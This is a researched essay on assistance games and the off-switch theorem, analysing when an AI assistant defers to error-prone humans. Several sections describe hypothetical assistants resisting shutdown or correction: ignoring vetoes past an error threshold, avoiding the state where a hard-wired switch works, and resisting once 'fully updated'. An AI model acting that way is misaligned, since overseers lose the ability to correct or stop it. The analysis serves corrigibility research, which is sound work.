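# Whether formal guarantees for beneficial AI survive realistic human irrationality

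## Assistance games and what their guarantees assume about people

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant that share the same goal, the person's own. Only the person knows what that goal is, so the assistant must infer it from what the person does. Over the past decade, researchers have proved that under stated conditions such assistants learn what the person wants, ask before acting and let the person switch them off. Most of the proofs assume that the person chooses rationally or errs only in a simple random way. Real people are biased, hurried and sometimes want conflicting things, and researchers disagree about how much of these results holds for them.

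A bad choice can be hard for an assistant to interpret. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an agent, Alice, who takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but turns aside when she nears a doughnut shop and eats there. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, so her route was a poor one whichever place she preferred. If an assistant that saw this had to order her lunch, it would have to consider that Alice may like doughnuts best, may have taken a wrong turn by chance, or may have wanted the café, and still want it, but given in to temptation. Evans and colleagues gave their inference program three trips by one agent, two ending in doughnuts and one at the café. A version that allowed for temptation put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. A version that didn't inferred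 a preference for doughnuts and treated one of the trips as noise, so the same trips would lead to a different lunch order.

### From three principles to a game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known statement of this line of research in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as three principles for people who design AI. First, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. Second, the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Third, the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and "behaviour" to include any choice between options. The third principle makes human rationality relevant, because behaviour is evidence of preferences only under some assumption about how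 preferences produce behaviour, and that assumption is the assistant's human model.

Russell had already helped express the idea mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), written with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. The paper builds on the Markov decision process, a standard model of planning in AI. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function, which scores how good each step is. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

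*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This is the reverse of planning, which derives a policy from a reward function.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) alone does not make a helpful assistant. A robot that inferred its owner's reward function and adopted it would try to get coffee for itself in the morning, when it should be making coffee for the owner. This is easy to fix, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see a deeper problem in IRL's assumption that the person is an expert performing a task alone. Someone who wants to teach a robot will instead slow down, explain, and show it where the spare coffee is.

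Their cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game (CIRL), the original form of the assistance game discussed here, therefore has two players. Its ingredients are:

- a set of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the assistant, and the probabilities of moving between states;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state, both players' actions and θ;
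- a prior probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know, and a discount factor.

The game begins with a random draw of θ, which only the human sees. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected discounted sum of R.

Since both players receive the same reward, the human can gain by teaching the assistant. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The assistant watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. With θ = 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples, and someone considering only the immediate reward would make two staples, worth 1.02. The assistant would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead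 makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 in immediate reward, but the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. An observer who didn't know the human was teaching would count that choice as a mistake.

An assistant with the wrong human model can also fail when the person makes no errors. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with toy blocks in which the human wants one of two shapes. For the wanted shape, the only good next move is to place a block at the side. For the other shape, placing a block at the side or on top is equally good. An assistant running plain IRL sees the side move and raises the probability it assigns to the wanted shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b is below one third, the new probability is still below one half, so the assistant completes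 the wrong shape. The human's other move leads to the same wrong shape. An assistant that expects the human to be signalling can read the side move correctly. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning exactly solves a special class of assistance games. In general, exact solutions take too much computation to find while the assistant is running.

### Why free information does not hurt a rational chooser

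Proofs that an assistant will ask or wait rely on an older result about information. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth presents I. J. Good's 1967 version, in which someone who maximises expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by getting free information before choosing.

Neth's example is a race between two horses. A bet on either wins $1 or loses $2. The horses are equally likely to win, so each bet is worth −$0.50 on average and the best choice is not to bet. Now suppose that a free and accurate forecast will announce rain or sunshine, each equally likely, and that one horse has a 3/4 chance in rain and the other a 3/4 chance in sunshine. After the forecast, a bet on the favoured horse is worth $0.25 on average, so hearing the forecast before deciding raises the expected value of the decision from $0 to $0.25.

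The general argument is short. Write E for each thing the chooser might learn, p(E) for its probability and EU(f | E) for the expected utility of act f once the chooser has learned E. Then

Σ p(E) · max_f EU(f | E) ≥ max_f Σ p(E) · EU(f | E) = max_f EU(f)

On the left, the chooser may pick a different act for each E or use the same act for every E, which is the only option on the right.

Good's argument requires that the information be free, that the chooser's utilities stay fixed, and that the chooser be certain of updating correctly on the information. Neth argues that people have good reason to doubt that they will update correctly, and that this doubt can make it rational to refuse free information. Neth also mentions Good's later observation that the argument fails when one person decides whether someone else should learn something before choosing.

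When an assistant defers to a human by proposing an action and waiting, the human's answer both indicates whether the action is good and decides whether it happens. This does no harm if the human is rational. For that case, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved in *The Off-Switch Game* that an assistant unsure of what the human wants gains by leaving its off switch working.

The result can change if the human makes mistakes. Suppose a friend hears the forecast and bets for you, but picks the wrong horse with probability q. A wrong pick is worth −$1.25 on average, so the friend's help is worth 0.25 − 1.5q dollars. If q is greater than one sixth, you are better off not asking.

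### What the original results ask of the person

The CIRL model assumes that the human's reward function stays fixed throughout play, that the human knows it from the first move, and that the human acts on it by playing one half of the best pair of policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players to follow a joint plan is "clearly infeasible in reality". In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell also said that complete knowledge of one's objective "seems perhaps fishy", especially if the objective never changes. Hadfield-Menell gave the example of someone from a society without tea or coffee. The first cup that person picks is an experiment, and an assistant should not take it for a preference.

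Later work relaxes these assumptions, but not all at once. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve the game and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational, but they still assumed that the human fully knows the reward parameters. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) concerns a human who works from an estimate of the reward. The estimate has to improve, in that its total error over T rounds must grow more slowly than T.

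In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the human's preference change from round to round, provided that the sequence of preferences does not depend on how the players act. Over many rounds, the two players earn on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. But the theorem assumes that the human sees each preference exactly and runs a prescribed learning algorithm, and few people make everyday choices that way.

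### Four ways people depart from the assumption

Some errors are plain noise. A person who likes tea slightly more than coffee will now and then order coffee, for no reason worth modelling. The usual formula for this is the Boltzmann, or noisily rational, human, who chooses option a with probability

P(a) = exp(U(a)/β) / Σ exp(U(b)/β)

where U is the utility of an option, the sum runs over every available option b, and β is the noise level. Take two options one unit apart. At β = 1 the person picks the better one about 73% of the time and the worse one about 27%. If the gap is three units, the split is about 95 to 5, so costly mistakes are rare. At β = 0 the person never errs, and as β grows without limit the choice becomes a coin toss. Many papers, including Lazarski and Fisac's, write exp(βU) instead, so that a large β means a more rational person.

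One justification for the formula is that it satisfies R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom from mathematical psychology. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists two more: it assumes the least of any distribution that fits certain facts about observed behaviour, and it describes an agent who must spend energy to find out which option is best. But the formula can give odd results. In an example from *LESS is More* (2020), one route goes left and three nearly identical routes go right, and all four are equally good. The formula gives the left route a probability of 25%, though common sense suggests 50%.

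Unlike random noise, systematic bias pushes choices in the same direction each time, so more data will not average it out. A commuter who allows twenty minutes every morning for a thirty-minute journey has such a bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) modelled such biases by altering one term at a time in the equation that a rational planner solves. Their simulated humans overrate the chance of good outcomes, overrate their control over events, feel losses more than gains, or look only a few steps ahead. An assistant that treated a systematically biased human as merely noisy could end up worse off than if it had kept its initial guess about what the human wanted. With the right model of the bias, it could learn more than it would from a perfectly rational human.

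*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that fitting the noise level β to a biased person can help but cannot always replace a model of the bias.

Limited computation produces errors that depend on how hard the problem is. Someone who chooses sensibly between two health-insurance plans may compare only the monthly prices when there are sixty. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) raises the possibility that many other biases are also shortcuts for making reasonably good decisions with little computation. If so, bias and limited computation are hard to separate, and an assistant that learned a person's habits on easy choices could misjudge the same person on hard ones.

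People's preferences can also conflict with each other. Evans and colleagues give the standard example of a person who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Dividing each sum by one plus the delay in days reproduces the pattern. This values the payments at 100 and 55 in the first choice, and at about 3.2 and 3.4 in the second. When day 30 arrives, the person switches to the $100 merely because time has passed.

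Alice's lunch could be a case of systematic bias or of conflicting preferences, and her route is the same either way. She may have one true ranking with the café at the top, in which case temptation is a bias that leads her to choose against it. Or her wish at the doughnut counter may count for as much as her wish when she set out, in which case she has no single ranking for a bias to distort.

### What can happen to a guarantee

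When the human acts irrationally, one of four things can happen to a guarantee proved for a rational human. The example of the friend at the racetrack can illustrate each.

| Fate | Meaning | The friend who bets for you |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The guarantee holds at full strength | The friend overrates the effect of the weather but still picks the right horse: you gain $0.25 on average |
| Smaller margin | The guarantee holds, with less to spare | The friend picks the wrong horse one time in ten: you gain $0.10 |
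| Conditional on a correct human model | The guarantee holds only if the assistant models the errors correctly | The friend always picks the wrong horse: if you know this and can reverse the bet, you gain $0.25; if you trust the friend, you lose $1.25 |
| Failed | The guarantee no longer holds | The friend picks the wrong horse one time in five, at random: you lose $0.05 and should not have asked |

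Researchers hold roughly four views on how the guarantees apply to real people. Russell and others hold that the guarantees still apply if the assistant models people's errors. Critics reply that an assistant cannot learn the right model by watching people, because behaviour alone does not separate what they want from the mistakes they make. A more radical objection is that people have no single utility function to serve, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore argues for assistants that allow for options a person cannot rank. A fourth group would change the theorems and look for guarantees that assume less about people.

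## The off-switch theorem, with a rational and with an erring human

The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single decision, which makes it simple enough to show exactly how much human error its guarantee can tolerate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed it to address an old worry that an assistant with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Earlier researchers tried to remove that reason by adjusting the assistant's utility function, but at best they got an assistant that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted one that prefers to leave the switch working.

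The assistant has one action in mind. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- act at once, without giving the human a say, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (yielding U) or switches the assistant off (yielding 0).

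Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)·U] on average, and the best alternative is worth E[U] or 0, whichever is larger. The assistant's incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0} = min{ −E[U·(1 − π(U))], E[U·π(U)] }

The first term in the last pair of braces compares waiting with acting, and the second compares waiting with switching off. Waiting is the best choice if Δ is positive.

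### When the human is rational

A rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0. Acting yields U and switching off yields 0, so neither can do better than waiting, whatever the value of U.

The formula gives the same result. For a rational human, −U·(1 − π(U)) equals −U when U is negative and 0 otherwise, while U·π(U) equals U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Neither quantity can be negative, so Δ is at least zero. If the assistant assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, both averages are above zero and waiting is strictly best. This is Theorem 1 of the paper.

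Russell illustrates the theorem with an assistant that is deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel. The booking might be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, she agrees 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, changes the range to −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90% sure she wants the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking 40.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the argument holds even for a highly confident assistant, and it does, but the incentive to ask has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

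Neth also argues that the theorem, like Good's argument about free information, requires the AI to maximise expected utility and to update correctly, and that an AI may do neither. A designer might prefer an assistant that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and correct updating is computationally intractable in general. Neither requirement matters much in this one-shot game with a rational human, since waiting has at least as good an outcome as not waiting in every case and the assistant merely carries out the human's answer. They matter once the human can err, or once the assistant hears the answer and then decides for itself.

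A corollary covers an assistant that is certain of U. Suppose it knows that the action is worth +5. Acting yields 5 and waiting yields 5·π(5), so waiting is as good only if the human is certain to allow the action. If the action is worth −5, switching off yields 0 and waiting yields −5·π(−5), so waiting is as good only if the human is certain to stop it. An assistant with nothing left to learn about U will therefore wait only for a human who never errs, and even then it is indifferent. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues print the two cases of this formula the wrong way round, which would make waiting optimal for any human at all. The definition of Δ gives the signs used here.)

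### When the human sometimes gives the wrong answer

The corollary makes human error look fatal, but it describes an extreme case. Suppose instead that the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that the human gives the wrong answer at rate e, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting yields +10 when the action is good and the human allows it, and −10 when the action is bad and the human allows it anyway:

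10·p·(1 − e) − 10·(1 − p)·e = 10(p − e)

Acting yields 10(2p − 1). When p is above one half, waiting is better if e is below 1 − p, which is how often the assistant would be wrong if it acted. It therefore waits only if the human errs less often than the assistant would by acting.

| Probability p that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, no human error | Waiting, e = 0.05 | Assistant waits if e is below |
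|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 0.01 |

A human who errs one time in twenty keeps control of the unsure assistant in the first row by a wide margin but loses control of the assistant in the last row. So the guarantee's margin shrinks as the error rate rises, and the guarantee fails once the rate passes the threshold. Neth finds the same pattern in the second hotel example, where the assistant stops asking once it assigns more than about a 1.2% chance to a misleading answer. A bad connection could cause such an answer, but Neth also mentions lying and self-deception, which are harder to fix.

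When the bad outcome is more harmful, it is worth waiting for a less reliable human, even if that outcome is rare. If p stays at 0.99 but the bad outcome has a value of −100, acting is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, and waiting is worth 9.9(1 − e) − e, or 9.9 − 10.9e. The threshold rises from 0.01 to about 0.092, so the assistant would wait for someone who is wrong one time in eleven.

Past the threshold the assistant ignores its off switch, but that doesn't make the person worse off. With p = 0.99, a gain or loss of 10 at stake and e = 0.05, the person gets 9.8 on average from an assistant that acts and 9.4 from one that asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. The case for ignoring the switch depends on p and e being right. An assistant that is overconfident,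 or that overestimates how often people err, stops asking by the same arithmetic.

### The formula for a normal belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general expression, their Theorem 2, for an assistant whose belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The derivation uses a standard identity. For a normal U and a smooth function f with slope f′,

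E[U·f(U)] = μ·E[f(U)] + σ²·E[f′(U)]

Putting f = π gives the second term in the definition of Δ, and putting f = π − 1 gives the first. The slope is π′ both times, so

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] + min{ −μ·E[1 − π(U)], μ·E[π(U)] }

If μ is positive, the first term in the braces is the smaller one, and it equals −μ times the probability that the human switches the assistant off. If μ is negative, the second is smaller, and it equals −|μ| times the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. (The printed proof assigns these two cases the wrong way round as well, though its final formula is right.) In both cases the probability is that of a correction, meaning that the human overrules what the assistant would have done alone. Hence

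Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(correction)

The first part is the value gained because the human's answer depends on U. It grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with the slope of π, which measures how much more likely the human is to allow a better action. The second part is the value that would be lost if corrections came at random. If the average slope is negative, so that the human tends to block good actions and allow bad ones, the assistant never waits.

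Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann human for their plots, but a similar model is easier to compute. Suppose the human misjudges U by a normally distributed error with standard deviation τ, and allows the action if it seems worth more than zero. Then π(U) = Φ(U/τ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The average slope of π is φ(μ/s)/s and the probability of a correction is Φ(−|μ|/s), where s = √(σ² + τ²) and φ is the standard normal density.

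Take μ = σ = 1, so that the assistant expects the action to be worth 1 but considers it plausible that the action is harmful. For a human who makes no errors (τ = 0), the credit is 0.242 and the cost is 0.159, so Δ is about +0.083. At τ = 1, the credit falls to 0.220 and the cost rises to 0.240, so Δ is about −0.020 and the assistant acts without asking. Δ changes sign at a τ of roughly 0.88. If the assistant is less sure, with σ = 2, Δ at τ = 1 is about +0.318, so the same error-prone human is well worth consulting.

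Inflating an assistant's σ makes it defer more but also makes it less useful, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain. They imagine a designer who knows from market research how customers' preferences vary, and whose assistant gets a noisy reading of each customer's own preference. The designer could make the assistant treat the reading as noisier than it is, but the assistant would then discard information about the customer. In their simulations, the assistant's value to the customer peaks when σ matches the uncertainty that the evidence leaves, and falls when σ is higher or lower.

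Making the assistant more uncertain than the evidence warrants also lowers the payoff in the discrete example. Suppose the evidence supports p = 0.99 and the human errs 5% of the time, but the designer has made the assistant believe p is 0.9. The assistant asks, and the person gets 9.4 on average, when acting would have brought 9.8. The loss is larger if the assistant must choose among many actions, because it has to pick one to propose before the human can respond, and an assistant with inflated doubts chooses badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the sacrifice needed to secure a given incentive to wait grows with the number of options.

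### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

A normally distributed belief and Boltzmann noise are convenient assumptions, but real people's errors are often lopsided. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) assumes neither. Game theory defines every player as rational, so an erring human is not properly a player. The paper therefore replaces the erring human with an equivalent rational player. The human has only two possible answers, so a mistake always means giving the worse one. This means someone who answers correctly with probability r behaves just like a rational player who has utility function u with probability r and −u otherwise. The assistant doesn't know which of the two it faces, and if it faces the second, their interests are completely opposed.

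The assistant's best move turns out to depend on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's chance of answering correctly in each case. Acting beats waiting if

P(good) × P(human blocks it | good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(human blocks it | bad) × average harm

The left side is the value lost to mistaken vetoes, and the right side is the harm that correct vetoes prevent. (The paper's printed version contains errors, so the version here is derived from the payoffs.) The formula extends the theorem from random noise to systematic bias, and the direction of the bias matters. In the earlier example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −100 otherwise. An anxious person who blocks every bad action and 12% of the good ones loses about 1.19 in expected value and prevents 1.00 in expected harm, so the assistant bypasses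 that person. If a person approves everything, both sides are zero and the assistant is indifferent. Even if it leaves the switch working, that person never uses it.

A systematically biased human does not break the result, provided that the assistant has the five numbers right. If the anxious person blocks only 5% of the good actions but the assistant believes the figure is 12%, it bypasses someone whose vetoes would have been worth about 0.5 per decision. The person's benefit therefore depends on the assistant having a correct model of them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis* takes the five numbers as given and offers no way to learn them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a matching condition by another route, finding that an assistant facing a boundedly rational human keeps its switch only if it is uncertain. All these versions assume that the human knows what the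 action is worth, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that without this assumption even a rational human may not be enough.

In a game with one assistant, more human error of any kind makes waiting less valuable, but this does not always hold with two assistants. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, let two assistants each choose between acting and asking a human who answers correctly with a fixed probability. In one case, the assistants don't know whether they are in a game where each has a single best action whatever the other does, or one like rock-paper-scissors, where each one's best action depends entirely on the other's. The calculated equilibria include a region where one assistant becomes more inclined to ask as the human becomes less rational. Thresholds from the one-assistant game are therefore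 a poor guide to a team of assistants.

### What obedience costs

The human in the off-switch game can only allow or forbid an action. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a human who gives an order in every round. The assistant may follow the order or choose its own action instead. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights. They measure obedience as the probability that the assistant follows the order, and compare the assistant's reward with that of one that always obeys.

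The best possible assistant averages over its beliefs about the weights and picks the action that is best for that average. In expectation, it never does worse than the blindly obedient assistant, and the two behave identically only if the human is rational. If the human errs at random, it infers what the human wants from many past orders and then disregards the mistaken ones. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is optimal. Its eventual advantage over the obedient assistant is larger when the human makes more mistakes, but it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative. In the simulations, obedience starts high and declines as the assistant learns.

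Always obeying an erring human therefore leads to worse outcomes, and a perfect assistant would sometimes disobey. Milli and colleagues then ask what happens if the assistant's model is wrong. An assistant that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the weights that make the observed orders most probable, takes the same actions whatever level of random noise it assumes. The weights and the noise level enter the Boltzmann formula only as a ratio, so a wrong β rescales all the estimated weights equally and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A wrong β can change what the theoretically optimal assistant does, because that assistant combines the orders with prior beliefs, and β determines how much each of them counts.

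A model that leaves out something the person cares about does more harm than one that includes something irrelevant. For example, an assistant controlling a thermostat with three settings might assume that comfort either rises or falls steadily with temperature. No weights in its model make the middle setting best, so it will never obey a request for it. In the simulations, an assistant with missing features disobeyed more than it should have and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. An assistant with irrelevant extra features was more obedient and still ended up doing better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards including more features.

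Milli and colleagues also propose a test. The assistant obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how many of those orders it would have followed if each had been the first it received. A maximum likelihood assistant should follow nearly all of them, so a low count suggests that the assistant's model lacks a feature, and the assistant then obeys all later orders. The test worked in simulation, where the humans were all noisily rational, but they acknowledge that real humans are not.

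### When the error is in the assistant

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that an off switch is for emergencies in which the assistant's design has gone wrong, and that the theorem assumes these emergencies don't happen. The human in his example makes no serious error. A safe action yields 1, and a risky one yields 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on a parameter the human knows. There is a 0.9 probability that the programmers have written the assistant's reward function correctly, and a 0.1 probability that they have made a sign error that leads the assistant to read the −50 as +54.

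A faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it expects to gain at least 2. Five per cent of the time the action loses 50, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the game's gains can offset. Adding an off switch changes nothing if the assistant decides for itself whether to heed it. It hears the order to stop, updates its beliefs about the parameter and still calculates that going on is better. Theorem 1 doesn't apply because it evaluates the choice by the assistant's own beliefs about U, and here those beliefs are wrong in a way that no instruction can correct.

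If the programmers instead hard-wire the assistant to stop on command, the human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown whenever the assistant does something else. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty assistant will avoid the state in which the switch works if it finds a way to, and the large loss returns. Carey tries two patches. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but a correctly built assistant then shuts itself down too, which makes it useless. The second compensates the assistant for exactly what it would lose by stopping. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the assistant slightly worse off, but fails if avoidance brings even a trivial gain, for instance because the switch's hardware is useful for something else.

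Carey's objection also applies to the test that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose the assistant can't tell two actions apart, and always performs the worse one when it tries to perform either. It watches the human repeatedly choose the better one, predicts every choice perfectly and passes the test. When it takes over, it performs the worse one every time. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong, and an assistant with no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system could probably be described as an assistance game, but he does not supply one.

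A wrong model of the human can cause the same harm as Carey's sign error, because the assistant uses that model to infer U from orders and vetoes. In that case, the guarantee fails even if the human's veto would have been right.

### When the assistant has learned enough

The assistant waits because it is uncertain, but it becomes less uncertain as it watches people. In Theorem 2, if σ shrinks towards zero while the human keeps making mistakes, the benefit from uncertainty disappears, the loss from mistaken corrections remains, and Δ falls below zero. A single approval can be enough to stop the assistant from asking. In the discrete example with p = 0.6 and e = 0.05, the assistant asks first. If the person says yes, p rises to about 0.966, above the threshold of 0.95, and the assistant takes the same action without asking next time.

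Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases an objection on this, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an assistant that gives equal probability to three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. All three are wrong. When the assistant starts making blue paperclips, its programmers rush to switch it off. According to the off-switch argument, the assistant will conclude that the programmers know better and that it should let them stop it. But it could instead stay on, find out which of the three theories fits best and act on that one, which it judges better than being off. Since it can foresee that it will eventually learn all it can, it already has a reason to resist while it is still uncertain.

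Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded part of this in their original paper. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U. They note that an assistant with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then choose. Clark (2026) draws a similar boundary in *The Veto Variable*. If an assistant treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in being overruled, a human veto is only a risk to that goal, even if the goal is human welfare. A welfare goal rules out harming people but still allows the assistant to arrange matters so that they never use the veto. Clark accepts that an assistant with well-calibrated doubts about its goal will prefer to defer to a sufficiently rational human.

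Russell's main reply, which Alexander prints, is that the example's result depends on its assumptions. An assistant could be "100% certain of a very bad U" only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every better theory at the start. With a broad enough prior, the assistant stays uncertain and keeps asking until it learns what people actually want. After that, nothing is lost if it refuses to stop, just as nothing is lost when a parent ignores a furious toddler. Russell adds that a small error would be tolerable, since an assistant that secured 99.9% of what people want would probably still do far better than they could unaided.

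He also points out that "keep observing" is itself an action. If the human might object to it, because it uses scarce resources or blocks the railway, the assistant should propose it and wait. This reply relies on Theorem 1, so it depends on the human being rational. The assistant will usually be almost certain that continued observation is harmless. That resembles the last row of the table, where a human error rate above 1% is enough for the assistant to ignore a veto.

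Yudkowsky answers that an assistant stops asking once further evidence is no longer worth the trouble of getting it, which happens well before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can currently state to end up far from what people really value. He says a rule that did learn human values correctly would make an assistant safe to leave in charge, which is different from making it correctable. Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky's argument works if the assistant could end up with a wrong model that nobody can fix, and that Russell's works otherwise.

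Human irrationality can produce such a model without an absurd prior about paperclips. Suppose the assistant watches the person choose the action with p = 0.6 for herself three times. If her errors are independent and occur 5% of the time, the chance that the action is bad for her falls to about one in 10,000. But if her errors are systematic, so that she makes the same mistake all three times or not at all, three choices give no more evidence than one, and the true chance is about one in 30. An assistant that treats these errors as independent therefore underestimates the chance that the action is bad by a factor of more than 300. If she later reached for the off switch, it would still be 99.8% sure that the action was good for her and would treat the veto as a mistake. Its prior included the right theory of what she wants, and the fault lies entirely in its model of how she errs.

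## The view that the guarantees extend if human errors are modelled

Russell, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and their colleagues do not believe that people are rational. They assumed rationality in the early theorems to keep the mathematics simple, and they think the approach can work with a weaker assumption. A person's behaviour must depend on what the person wants, and the assistant must know roughly how. Mistaken choices can meet this condition, as when a friend at the racetrack always picks the wrong horse. On this view, evidence of human bias is a reason to improve the human model while keeping the assistance game.

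### Mistakes as evidence of what people want

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes Harriet, who slaps her ten-year-old, Alice, in anger and frustration. Her robot, Robbie, should normally attribute this to anger and poor self-control rather than infer that she likes hurting her child. Robbie can also learn from her anger. If Harriet is furious that Alice won't do her homework, that is evidence of how much she wants Alice to do well at school. Russell concedes that machines are at a disadvantage here because they can't simulate an experience internally to see what emotion it produces, but he expects rudimentary models of emotion to prevent the "most egregious errors". The off-switch theorem needs more than this, since a model could avoid gross errors and still misjudge how often Harriet's vetoes are mistaken.

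Russell also drops the assumption that people know what they want. He has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage, and he won't know which group he belongs to until he tastes it. He also can't say which of two positions in the board game Go he prefers, but there the reason is that he can't compute where each leads. A school leaver choosing between librarian and coal miner has both problems, so her answer is only indirect evidence of her preferences. Russell therefore defines preferences over whole future lives, as if a person could watch a film of each and then choose. He thinks this uncertainty poses no particular difficulty for his approach, because some algorithms already allow for a person who is still learning her own preferences.

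An experiment described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman presents a harder case. Volunteers held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, and on another occasion did the same followed by 30 more seconds at 15°C. Most chose to repeat the longer version, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman explained that people remember the worst moment and the last one and mostly neglect duration. He called the choice a mistake, but he also wrote that a theory of well-being cannot ignore what people want. Russell doesn't settle the matter either. Harriet might simply prefer five moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five worth 10 each, although the totals are 40 and 50, and nothing in mathematics rules that out. An assistant could perfectly predict that someone would choose the longer version and still not know whether to provide it or protect them from it.

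Preference change troubles Russell more. Finding out that you like durian is learning about your preferences, not changing them, but people's wishes about medical treatment often change dramatically when they fall seriously ill, and it isn't clear which wishes should count. A machine may also have a reason to change people's preferences, because some are easier to satisfy than others. Russell rejects a ban on all such influence as impossible, since any useful robot will affect what its owner wants. He suggests that machines might instead learn which processes of preference change people find acceptable. This is a proposal for research, and it does without the original game's assumption that the reward function is fixed.

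### When a biased choice reveals more than a rational one

The claim that biased behaviour still carries information is testable, and Chan and colleagues tested it in simulation. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state for a rational planner:

V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each one, r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. The planner picks the action a with the highest total. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

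| Part changed | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | Boltzmann noise | Picks better actions more often, but not always |
| Probabilities P | Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are |
| Probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good or of bad outcomes |
| Reward r | Prospect bias | Weighs losses and gains differently, and feels large amounts less than in proportion |
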